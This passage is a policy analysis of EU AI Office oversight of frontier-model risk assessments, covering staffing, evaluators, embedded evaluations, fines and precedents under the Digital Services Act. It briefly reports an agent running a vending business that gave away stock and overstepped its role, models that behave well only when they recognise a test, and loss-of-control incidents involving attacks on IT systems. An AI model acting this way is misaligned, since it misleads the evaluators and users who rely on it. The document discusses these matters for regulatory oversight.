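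Third, the AI Office has limited insight into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings before and after release. For example, a test may have produced an alarming result months before anyone in authority at the company saw it.

GovAI makes nine recommendations, with five priority areas:

- Providers should evaluate the biological risks of trusted access.
- They should set up processes for monitoring after release, for escalating findings and for reporting incidents.
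- They should report how well their safeguards work against biological misuse, including when people try to defeat them.
- They should link each capability threshold to a named response, so that it is clear in advance what the company will do on reaching it.
- They should report biological uplift, the help that a model gives to someone attempting harm, in a standardised format.

Some of the nine recommendations depend on further action by the AI Office, such as new guidance or a revised Code. Of the five priorities, the standardised format most clearly needs this, because one company can't create a common format. Providers could act on the other four now, and the Code already requires some of this work. Guidance would still help with safeguards, for which GovAI proposed a common evaluation standard in June 2026. Without one, companies can report that their safeguards held whether they gave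 testers a day or a month.

GovAI also works for the AI Office. It belongs to the consortium that won the part of the tender on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to SecureBio, another member. This makes GovAI's proposals more likely to be workable, but it also gives GovAI a stake in how the Office reviews these risks.

A common format also has drawbacks. Providers may concentrate on whatever it covers, and a poorly chosen baseline would affect every report. The AI Office could reduce these problems by requiring a small set of comparable results and letting providers add their own.

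### Agents that change with their surroundings

AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision, are harder to fit into a risk model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates this with a vending machine in Anthropic's office that the company's model Claude had to run at a profit. Claude found suitable suppliers, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

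A later version, with better models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The good results at Anthropic were a poor guide to its behaviour among other people. A provider that tests an agent in one simulated company could be misled in the same way, with much higher stakes.

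Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on three tacit assumptions: a system has clear boundaries when it reaches the market, its risks stay fairly stable, and people in well-defined roles can take responsibility for it. Agents strain all three because they acquire new tools, adapt over long tasks and interact with other software. The company that trained the model, the company that built the agent and the company using it also each know only part of what is going on.

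The probability of a step in a risk model may depend on a connection that somebody adds after release. The Code partly allows for this through its rules on affordances and on monitoring after release. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that the Code requires much more than the Act on misuse and cybersecurity. But a provider can only model the uses it can foresee, and it may never learn how a customer has set up an agent. Periodic reports suit a product that changes every few months better than one whose permissions may change daily.

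The AI Office could reasonably expect a provider to test an agent in several dissimilar environments and report the worst result as well as the average. It could also ask which added tools or permissions would invalidate the risk model, and whether the provider would notice if customers added them.

### Turning general wording into a checklist

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, shows how to make general wording in another part of the Code more precise. It deals with Commitment 8, which covers how a company divides the work of managing systemic risk among its own people. Under Measure 8.1, the company must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The other two measures concern resources and a healthy risk culture.

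The report applies the usual methods of legal interpretation, considering the text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as well as related law. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. After a comparison with best practice in other safety-critical industries, it sets priorities for carrying out each measure and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification.

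No comparable report seems to exist for Commitments 2 to 4, which contain the rules on scenarios, risk modelling and acceptable risk. The same method would work there. Take the "appropriate" scenarios of Measure 2.2. The ordinary meaning of the word rules out a single number for every risk. The context shows that providers must base their modelling on the scenarios and match their testing to the attackers in them, so a scenario has to identify an attacker and a series of steps. The purpose is to decide whether the risk is acceptable, so the set must include any plausible pathway that could change the decision. A reviewer could then ask:

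- Does each scenario specify who or what causes the harm, the steps involved and the damage?
- Has the provider explained which plausible pathways it left out?
- Could any of those pathways make the risk unacceptable?
- Did the provider revise its scenarios after incidents or unexpected test results?

This kind of checklist is better for finding missing work than bad work. A provider could answer every question properly and still give a step a 5% probability when the evidence points to 50%. But a junior official can use the checklist, which leaves specialists more time to examine the estimates.

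The Commitment 8 report isn't binding. A checklist for Commitments 2 to 4 would carry more weight if the AI Office issued it as guidance, because the Code's recitals require signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance on the Act.

### The reliance on providers' own declarations

All these checks start with what the provider reports. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, object to this in an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined the letter. The signatories argue that the most demanding obligations rest on self-declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify these, for instance on compute use and evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

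The signatories consider this urgent because the latest models have dangerous cyberattack capabilities and because AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents during 2026. They also want the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removing models from the market. They want the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed. The letter and *Regulating AI Agents* are not entirely independent, since Gardhouse and Oueslati both work at The Future Society.

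The objection accurately describes how information flows. The provider writes the scenarios, runs most of the tests, chooses the experts and sets the level of acceptable risk. The Commission has the legal power to check much of this, so the letter's objection is mainly about whether the Commission has the means to do so.

More capacity would help the AI Office check some claims far more than others. It can compare a figure for training compute with hardware records, and it can repeat a test, but forecasts of how criminals will behave remain a matter of judgement. Inspection can't confirm that an expected loss of €200 million is acceptable, because that isn't a factual claim.

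There is also a case for leaving providers some discretion. The Code's recitals call finding the most effective methods "an evolving challenge", and Martino Lena thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target when the technology changes so quickly. If the Commission had prescribed a list of benchmarks in 2025, it might well have chosen the popular ones that Prandi and colleagues examined, and providers would now be putting effort into tests that provide no information about loss of control.

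This is a good argument against prescribing a method, but it doesn't justify letting providers decide which of their choices to disclose. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points where value judgements are unavoidable, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Providers would record what they decided at each point, such as how to count refusals in capability tests, and why. The AI Office could then see which companies differ from the rest and challenge their reasons without prescribing an answer.

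Providers could fill in such a taxonomy with stock phrases, and a company that differs from the others may be the only one that is right. The taxonomy would still give the AI Office a more specific starting point than the Code's general duty to justify acceptance criteria. Martino Lena wants the taxonomy in the next revision of the Code. The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter suggested reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review around July 2027. They also urged the AI Office to issue guidance continuously in the meantime.

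## Who does the reviewing?

The Commission's ability to check what providers tell it depends largely on who does the checking. The AI Office's safety unit, which deals with the most capable models, had between 36 and a little over 40 staff in 2026. The Commission can also consult a panel of scientists, appoint experts for a particular evaluation and pay contractors. The EU's cybersecurity agency is testing models as well, and providers that follow the Code must bring in outside evaluators. Most of these people test AI models, and only some will read a risk model.

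### Staff of the AI Office

The AI Office is much larger than the part of it that supervises models. The European Commission lists six units in the Office, including ones for robotics, health and innovation. The AI Safety unit is mainly responsible for reviewing risk models, and the Regulation and Compliance unit provides legal support.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave two staff figures in a parliamentary reply, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Other figures come from Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, from the Cypriot newspaper Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), and from a *New York Times* article that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

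| Source | Date | Whole AI Office | AI Safety unit | Safety and compliance units together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's description of the Office | Undated | More than 125 | – | – |
| Virkkunen's reply | Before August 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 | – |
| Stan | 28 July 2026 | – | 36 | – |
| Politis | About 30 July 2026 | – | – | 71 |
| *New York Times* | 27 September 2026 | – | About 40 | – |

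The figures of 36 and 71 are consistent if the compliance unit had 35 people. Virkkunen gave an earlier, higher figure for the safety unit. Some people may have left since, or vacancies and temporary staff may have been counted differently. She also said that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise should help more with reviewing a risk model of ransomware than one of biological weapons.

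The safety unit had no head for its first year and a half. Bertuzzi reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025) that Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy, took over in December 2025. The Office still had no lead scientific adviser at that point.

When enforcement began, the European Commission announced that Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford would be the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), he will support the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, including testing and evaluation as well as innovation and adoption. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his research as the verification and control of stochastic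 systems, whose behaviour is partly random. Researchers in this field try to prove that a system will stay within set limits, or to calculate how likely it is to do so. That is useful training for someone who has to judge probability estimates. But the pathways in a risk model also involve criminals, hospitals and company networks, which are much harder to describe mathematically than an autonomous vehicle.

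### Recruitment

In July 2026 the Commission invited applications for about 40 more jobs in the two units. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) says hiring will be spread over 2027 and depends on the budget, so the Commission may fill fewer. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report, described an expansion by 38 people who "will begin monitoring AI companies". If these are the same posts, most of the 38 were not yet at work when enforcement started.

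The call also indicates that the Office conducts its investigations in case teams of technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The technology specialists run evaluations and analyse possible infringements, while the operations staff track exchanges with each provider and flag inconsistencies or missed deadlines.

The technical profiles include specialists in each of the Code's four specified risks, in AI risk assessment, and in forecasting and scenario analysis. The last two kinds of specialist are the closest fit for reviewing risk models, since an expert at bypassing a model's safeguards may have no particular insight into how many criminals would try to do so.

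Successful applicants get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. Applicants must pass the EU's general selection tests for contract staff and be EU citizens, which excludes American and British specialists who don't have an EU passport.

Hiring was already difficult in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two members of staff left that year for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that it could work like a start-up within government because it was free from much of the usual bureaucracy. The institute also had more money. It started with £100 million ($135 million), compared with the AI Office's €46.5 million ($55 million), according to the Center for Future Generations. If the AI Office's figure covers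 all six of its units, the gap in funding for safety work is even wider.

### How many reviewers would be enough

Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter on self-declarations, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain found the projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work, but does not break the 160 down by task or provider. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a short Czech news item, attributes the same demand to an open letter from eight think tanks.

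The target counts only people who supervise models. Transformer also mentions a figure of 160, but for the staff of the entire Office. If the Commission filled all 40 new posts and nobody left, the safety and compliance units would have about 111 people in total, some of whom would work on AI systems and prohibited practices instead of models.

A rough calculation with invented working times suggests that the staff shortage would affect evaluations more than the review of Model Reports. The Code's drafters assumed that its Safety and Security chapter would apply to 5 to 15 providers. Suppose there are 15, each sends two full Model Reports a year, and four people need three weeks to study each report. That comes to 360 weeks of work, or about eight full-time jobs. A unit of 36 could manage this while also developing tests and following new research. It would have much more trouble running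 several evaluations at once, each with specialists in a different risk, while the providers' lawyers contested every step.

AI Founders concludes that so few officials can only enforce the rules selectively, mostly in response to complaints. This is plausible for the many companies that make AI systems, but less so for signatories with systemic-risk models, because they have to send their Model Reports without being asked. For these signatories, understaffing would probably lead to shallow reviews rather than none.

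### The scientific panel

The scientific panel gives the AI Office access to specialists it could not easily hire. Its 60 members issue alerts, advise on how to classify and evaluate models, and support national authorities. According to the European Commission, their expertise includes risk assessment methods, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power. Most work at universities, and the rest work in the public sector, independent research or civil society.

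Members serve for 24 months, and the Commission can renew their terms. It chose no more than three nationals of any one country and gave preference to the under-represented sex where candidates were equally qualified. Unlike the Office's contract staff, members do not have to be EU citizens. Thirteen of them, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage from the United States, are listed under countries outside the EU.

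The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. According to the University of Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two other members belong to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two more used to. These ties show how small the field is. They do not make anyone dependent on a provider, but people who trained together may well overlook the same scenario.

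Anna Katariina Wisakanto, a former member of the centre, has worked on the kind of modelling the Code requires, including the method that uses coarse bands instead of exact probabilities. The panel therefore has at least one member who could explain in detail what is wrong with a provider's estimates.

Members act in a personal capacity and may not delegate their work. They have signed declarations of confidentiality and commitment, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Under the call for applications (European Commission, 2025), the Commission can replace members who no longer meet the independence requirements, and it keeps a reserve list of suitable experts. The published list of members still included Abate in November 2026, three months after the Commission announced his job at the AI Office. Either the list was out of date or he was advising the Office from within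 while sitting on the panel that is supposed to advise it independently.

The panel first met shortly before enforcement began. It met again in a special session on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models, how well models can be monitored, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. All three subjects are relevant to the assumptions in a risk model for loss of control. But the members have other jobs, so they can hardly be expected to go through every provider's report line by line.

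### Experts appointed for an evaluation

The Commission can have independent experts carry out its evaluations of models under Article 92 of the Act. Its implementing regulation of July 2026 provides three ways of finding them. The Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep the successful candidates on a standing list, from which it can later choose without a new selection. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can use an ordinary public procurement procedure.

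Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission, and the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert makes a declaration of interest and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

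Suppose an organisation tested a model for Google in March, and in November the Commission wants its help with a model from Mistral. The Commission has to take the Google contract into account when it decides whether to use the organisation, because the contract is less than a year old and the rule is not limited to the provider under investigation. The contract does not automatically disqualify the organisation.

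This discretion is probably unavoidable. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. Many of the most experienced evaluators gained their experience by working with providers, so a strict ban on such ties would exclude them. But under a lenient approach, an evaluator who hopes for a company's next contract has a reason to go easy on that company, and on its competitors too if a reputation for harshness could spread.

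Experts must keep sensitive information confidential and maintain proper security, and the Commission has to assess this before it appoints them. These requirements matter because an evaluation may involve a model's weights. A provider can raise concerns if it thinks an expert lacks the required independence or qualifications, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end an appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt or the security measures fail. It may also end one if the provider's objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. This high standard should discourage providers from using objections to gain time.

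### Contractors and the EU's cybersecurity agency

The contractors hired under the Commission's tender for technical assistance on AI safety, including SecureBio and GovAI, help the AI Office build its own risk models and tests. This work does not by itself entitle them to read a provider's risk model.

The same organisation may work for both the regulator and the providers, since OpenAI and Anthropic have also used SecureBio's tests. This helps because SecureBio knows which tests the companies have already seen. But if the Commission wanted to appoint SecureBio as an independent expert, it would consider any contract with a provider in the previous year when assessing SecureBio's independence.

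The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) has no such commercial ties. In September 2026 it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Pisonero Hernández had earlier reported that Anthropic offered the agency access to Mythos and that ENISA supports the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs. The access to Mythos therefore seems to have begun as an offer from the company, not as a formal evaluation under Article 92. Voluntary access is quicker, but the company can usually decide what it includes.

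ENISA's tests could help the AI Office check a risk model for cyber offence. If a provider assumed that its model could not find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, but ENISA's tests showed that it could, the provider would have to revise that step of the scenario. The results would be of little use for checking risk models for manipulation or biological weapons. ENISA also has a permanent role in the Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission broader advice on the Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The forum advises on subjects such as technical standards and problems with implementation, but it does not review individual Model Reports.

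### Evaluators whom providers must engage

The Code also requires each signatory to have adequately qualified, independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. A signatory can go without external evaluators for a particular risk if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also go without them if it started looking early, for instance with a public call, and still found no one suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

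That last condition should make the exception burdensome, because a provider whose tests no outsider has checked ought to add a wider safety margin. But the Code does not specify how much wider, so a provider could add very little.

The exceptions leave a gap that the drafters may not have foreseen. In September 2026, Saillofest (2026) reported in *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* that the US government had refused to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest models for independent evaluation. Washington reportedly wanted first access to new frontier models. A company in this position may know several excellent evaluators but be unable to use them before release, so it could not honestly claim that it had failed to find any.

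The provider could postpone its European release until the US government allowed the tests. It could also release the model without them and try to convince the AI Office that it had complied with Article 55 in another way, since the article requires evaluations but does not mention external evaluators. A signatory that did this would be departing from the Code, and the Office would have to decide how much weight to give the US government's objection.

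### Scoring qualifications and independence

The terms "adequately qualified" and "independent" leave room for a provider to choose a friendly or inexperienced evaluator. The AI Office is therefore developing a system for scoring evaluators on both criteria. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to a workshop. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for their experience with evaluations or their published work on AI governance, and experts from 19 of them took part on 15 July.

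The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, sets out the Office's criteria for evaluators. Evaluators should know the field in which the risk arises, have the skills to test for it, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. A biologist who has never tested an AI model could fall short of these criteria, as could an excellent testing company that earned most of its income from one provider.

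Participants generally liked the proposal but raised concerns and asked for clarification on matters including how to score financial and managerial independence. Financial independence is hard to define because somebody has to pay for the evaluation, and under the Code the provider normally hires the evaluator. Auditors of company accounts have the same problem. A score could reflect how much of an evaluator's income comes from one client, or whether payment depends on the result, but the evaluator would still be paid by the provider.

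Requiring a demanding score would also make it easier for a provider to argue that it could not find a qualified evaluator and may go without one, because fewer organisations would pass. The Office would do well to raise the required score gradually as more evaluators become available, or to tell providers which organisations currently meet it.

The report on the workshop gives the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. The Office has spoken of communicating "(parts of)" the scoring system, so some of it may remain internal. The system applies to evaluators providers engage. Members of the scientific panel and experts appointed by the Commission must meet separate requirements under the Act.

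### Who can examine the risk model itself

External evaluators test the AI model. The Code does not require a provider to have outsiders review its risk model, even though a mistake in it, such as a wrong estimate of the number of criminal groups, can make a good test useless.

| Who | Access to the provider's risk model | Access to the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff | Receive the results in the Model Report and can ask for the rest | Can test it in an evaluation under Article 92 |
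| Scientific panel | Only members working on a task for which the Commission obtains the information | Can test it if the Commission appoints them as experts |
| Appointed experts | If the Commission shares it for the evaluation | Test it on the Commission's behalf |
| Contractors under the tender | No automatic access, but they help the Office build its own risk models | Build the tests |
| ENISA | No automatic access, since Model Reports go to the AI Office | Testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra |
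| External evaluators | Whatever the provider shows them | Test it with access from the provider |

Only the AI Office's staff routinely receive the results of every signatory's risk modelling. Even with plenty of outside help on its tests, a small unit may have to judge most of the assumptions about attackers and victims on its own.

The Commission could change this without a new law. It could ask the scientific panel to examine how providers estimate a particular risk, and give the assigned members the relevant parts of the Model Reports. It could also appoint experts with a background in criminology or insurance alongside the testers, so that an evaluation of a provider's compliance covered the risk model as well as the AI model. Either step would take longer than running a set of tests and would mean showing trade secrets to more people.

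### Embedded evaluations

Embedded evaluations, a newer idea, would bring outsiders much closer to the people who write the risk model. Independent evaluators would get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited proposals on how to conduct such evaluations, in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for an online workshop in January 2027.

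Ordinary external evaluators usually arrive when a model is almost finished and leave when their tests are done. Embedded evaluators could follow the model's development. They might learn that the provider's experts had estimated an attack's success rate at anywhere from 5% to 30% before the provider chose 8% for its report, or that a proposed scenario was later dropped. They could also ask the people involved to explain these decisions.

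The AI Office asks how much access evaluators should have. Its examples include models that only the provider's staff use, training data, incident records, logs of how the company uses its models internally, and advance notice of new training methods. It also asks whether evaluators should stay permanently, for a fixed term or at intervals, and how to settle disputes when they want to look at something outside the agreed scope. A provider might reasonably refuse to share all its training data for a study of cyberattacks, but an evaluator who finds something alarming by chance should be able to follow it up.

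Long stays could weaken the evaluators' independence. People who share an office with a company's staff for a year may begin to see problems as the staff do, or hope for a job there. As possible safeguards, the call mentions rotating individual evaluators and setting cooling-off periods, which would normally keep them from moving straight to the company they had assessed. It also raises the possibility of public qualification tiers for embedded evaluators, perhaps with a regulator such as the AI Office doing the grading.

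The AI Office will use the proposals to select participants and prepare a discussion document. It particularly welcomes people who have carried out embedded evaluations or plan to soon, and it points to proposals by GovAI, Apollo Research and the AI Evaluator Forum. These groups know the practical difficulties best. Some may also want to do the work, which would give them an interest in qualification criteria they already meet.

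The Code does not currently require embedded evaluations explicitly. Providers could find it harder to dismiss them if the AI Office came to regard them as the state of the art for risks that short tests miss, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Much would then depend on what evaluators could do with their findings. The call includes questions about their right to publish, the grounds on which a provider could delay or redact a report, and whether the report should indicate if the missing parts affect its conclusions. For the review of risk models, the ability to take findings directly to the AI Office would matter even more. As contractors, evaluators could probably use its whistleblower tool, but an agreed channel would let them report an ordinary disagreement about a scenario without having to accuse the provider of breaking the law.

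## What can the AI Office do when a risk model falls short?

If a provider's risk model doesn't justify releasing its AI model, the Commission can require safeguards, take the AI model off the EU market or fine the provider. Ordering the provider to write a better risk model would be harder, because the Act's list of corrective measures doesn't clearly include that.

### Measures against the model

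The mildest outcome is a settlement. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests any measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate that risk during the dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this with competition cases in which a company promises to change its behaviour and the Commission ends the investigation without formally finding an infringement.

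In the invented ransomware example, the provider might commit to checking the identity of everyone who uses the model's hacking abilities. The provider would avoid a fine, and the AI Office would get an enforceable promise fairly quickly. But nobody would rule on whether the risk model had met the legal standard, so other providers would learn little from the case.

Without a settlement, the Commission can request three kinds of measures where "necessary and appropriate":

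- It can require the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative.
- It can require mitigation if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level.
- It can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These are called requests, but a provider that refuses one can face a fine.

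The provision that lets the Commission require compliance doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks. So although the Commission can order a provider to correct its technical documentation, it has no equally clear power to order a new risk assessment. It can require mitigation only if the evaluation shows that the AI model is dangerous, and a poor risk model isn't enough to show this. If evaluators got past the safeguards in eight attempts out of ten, as in the earlier example, the Commission could demand stronger safeguards, but not necessarily better risk modelling.

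The AI Act sets no specific precondition for the most severe measures. The Commission has publicly mentioned recalls, but a provider would argue that withdrawing a model because of a flawed document was disproportionate. A temporary restriction would be easier to defend. The Commission could limit the hacking tools to vetted customers until the provider had completed a sound assessment. This would be an indirect way to obtain the risk model, since it is unclear whether the Commission can demand one.

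A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall should also reach customers who already have the model. The difference matters little if the model runs on the provider's servers, since it can switch off access. If people have downloaded the parameters, neither measure will work well, because nobody can retrieve every copy.

### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for fining a provider. The first three are infringing the Act's rules, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, and denying the Commission access for an evaluation. The fourth is failing to answer a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response. Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can punish a refusal to answer without finding anything wrong with the model.

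The maximum fine in all four cases is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 contains no lower tier for failures involving information or access, although Lawfare gives one of 1% or €7.5 million.

Once turnover passes €500 million, 3% of it exceeds €15 million and becomes the maximum fine. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Lawfare puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. A company with a turnover of €100 million could still be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep every fine proportionate.

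Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and doesn't mention the corporate group. This could lead to a dispute with a company such as OpenAI, which names its Irish subsidiary as the provider responsible for complying with the Code. The Commission would presumably count the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases.

When the Commission sets a fine, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice and any commitments that the Commission has made binding. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a provider that appeals risks paying more.

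The article also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which build up for as long as a company fails to comply, but it authorises the Commission only to impose fines. A provider that paid its fine and left its risk model unchanged might therefore face a second case instead of daily penalties that add up.

### How a case proceeds

The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 governs cases that may end in a fine. The Commission can request information, test a model or require measures before it opens proceedings. After opening them, it sends the provider preliminary findings that explain what it believes the provider did wrong. The provider has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time. Its reply can be up to 50 pages long, excluding supporting evidence. The Commission then adopts a decision or closes the case. The regulation sets no deadline for this step.

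Once it has the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the full documents on the provider's behalf, but they can't pass on what they learn.

This arrangement matters if the AI Office has compared several companies' risk models. For example, it might accuse a provider of leaving out a scenario that three competitors included. The provider's outside experts could read the competitors' scenarios and check whether they were comparable, but the provider's own staff couldn't see them. Even the outside experts normally can't see internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel, although the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

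In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can even keep a model off the market, which could be its most useful power against an open model because it could act before anyone had downloaded the parameters.

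Interim measures are also open to legal challenge. Article 93 doesn't mention them, and Article 101 authorises the Commission to regulate only the "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" of proceedings. A provider could argue that a power to block a product goes beyond that. The regulation sets no maximum duration for interim measures, and Article 101 doesn't list disobeying them as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission may therefore prefer to request a restriction under Article 93 if it has time.

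The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures don't work, or if the decision to close relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It can also reopen a case if the model's systemic risks change significantly. This last ground suits risk models well, because a new tool or a new group of users can make an old estimate invalid.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting when the infringement ends if it is a continuing one. Every request for information, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. If a provider corrected its risk assessment on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until 1 March 2032. A request for information on 1 February 2030 would extend the deadline to 1 February 2035, and later requests could extend it to March 2037 at most. Court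 proceedings can add to these periods.

### Proving that a risk model is weak

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This is harder to establish for some flaws in a risk model than for others.

A missing risk model is the easiest shortcoming to prove. The AI Office can see whether a signatory's Model Report contains the results of risk modelling, and a signatory that has promised to include them can hardly leave them out by mistake. But breaking the Code isn't in itself an infringement, so the Commission would still have to show that the provider hadn't assessed systemic risk as Article 55 requires. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could reply that it had used another adequate method.

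If the risk model is misleading, the Commission has to compare what the provider reported with what the provider's staff knew. For example, the staff might have tested the safeguards twice and reported only the test that went well. It isn't entirely clear whether the fine for misleading information covers documents that a provider sends without being asked, such as a Model Report. The Commission can avoid this uncertainty by using Article 91 to formally request the report's key figures and the evidence for them. The provider would then have to correct the figures or risk a fine for repeating them.

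A risk model can also be complete and honest but badly reasoned. This is the hardest case for the Commission, which has to prove that the assessment fell below the legal standard. Showing that experts disagree about the numbers won't be enough. The standard is also loosely defined, because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art methods only for model evaluations, not for the wider risk assessment. A provider could therefore argue that any genuine assessment is sufficient. The Commission would answer that an assessment incapable of detecting a serious risk doesn't fulfil the duty.

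The Commission can more easily hold signatories of the Code to account for their risk models, because their promise to use state-of-the-art risk modelling gives it a more definite standard to apply.

A useful precedent comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to assess their systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns a Chinese online marketplace whose risk assessment was poor. The Commission found that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. Temu had also seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and hadn't properly examined how its recommendations and paid influencers could spread them.

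All three faults could occur in a risk model for cyberattacks. A provider might rely on general ransomware statistics without testing how much its own model adds to the risk. It might underestimate how often criminals get past the safeguards, or ignore the tools that let the model act without supervision.

The case against Temu was easier to prove, however. An independent organisation bought and tested Temu products for the Commission. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance data supported these findings. The Commission can test an AI model too, but it can't sample future cyberattacks to measure how many succeed.

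The legal wording also helped, because platforms must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 55 has no equivalent of "diligently", so the Temu decision supports a case against a weak AI risk model but does not settle it.

A written warning would make negligence easier to prove. If the AI Office had pointed out that a one-day test of the safeguards was too short, a provider that kept relying on it could hardly claim ignorance. Because there is no published guidance on scenarios and risk modelling, providers can otherwise say that nobody told them what an adequate analysis looked like.

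### What happened under the Digital Services Act

The DSA is the best indication of how the Commission might pursue such cases and how long they might take. Its rules for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. Lawfare reports that the Commission opened its first proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

*EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the early outcomes. X, Elon Musk's social network, was fined in December 2025. AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, had avoided a fine that June by agreeing to binding commitments supervised by a monitoring trustee. The commitments didn't cover everything, and the Commission later fined AliExpress for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). This was the largest DSA fine up to that point.

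In the latest case, the European Commission accuses Meta of not properly assessing the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It says Meta paid too little attention to specific tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as fake endorsements by public figures. In the AI Code's terms, the accusation is that Meta's scenarios were too general and its risk estimates inadequate. Meta can still respond before the Commission decides.

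| Company | Subject | Course of the case | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
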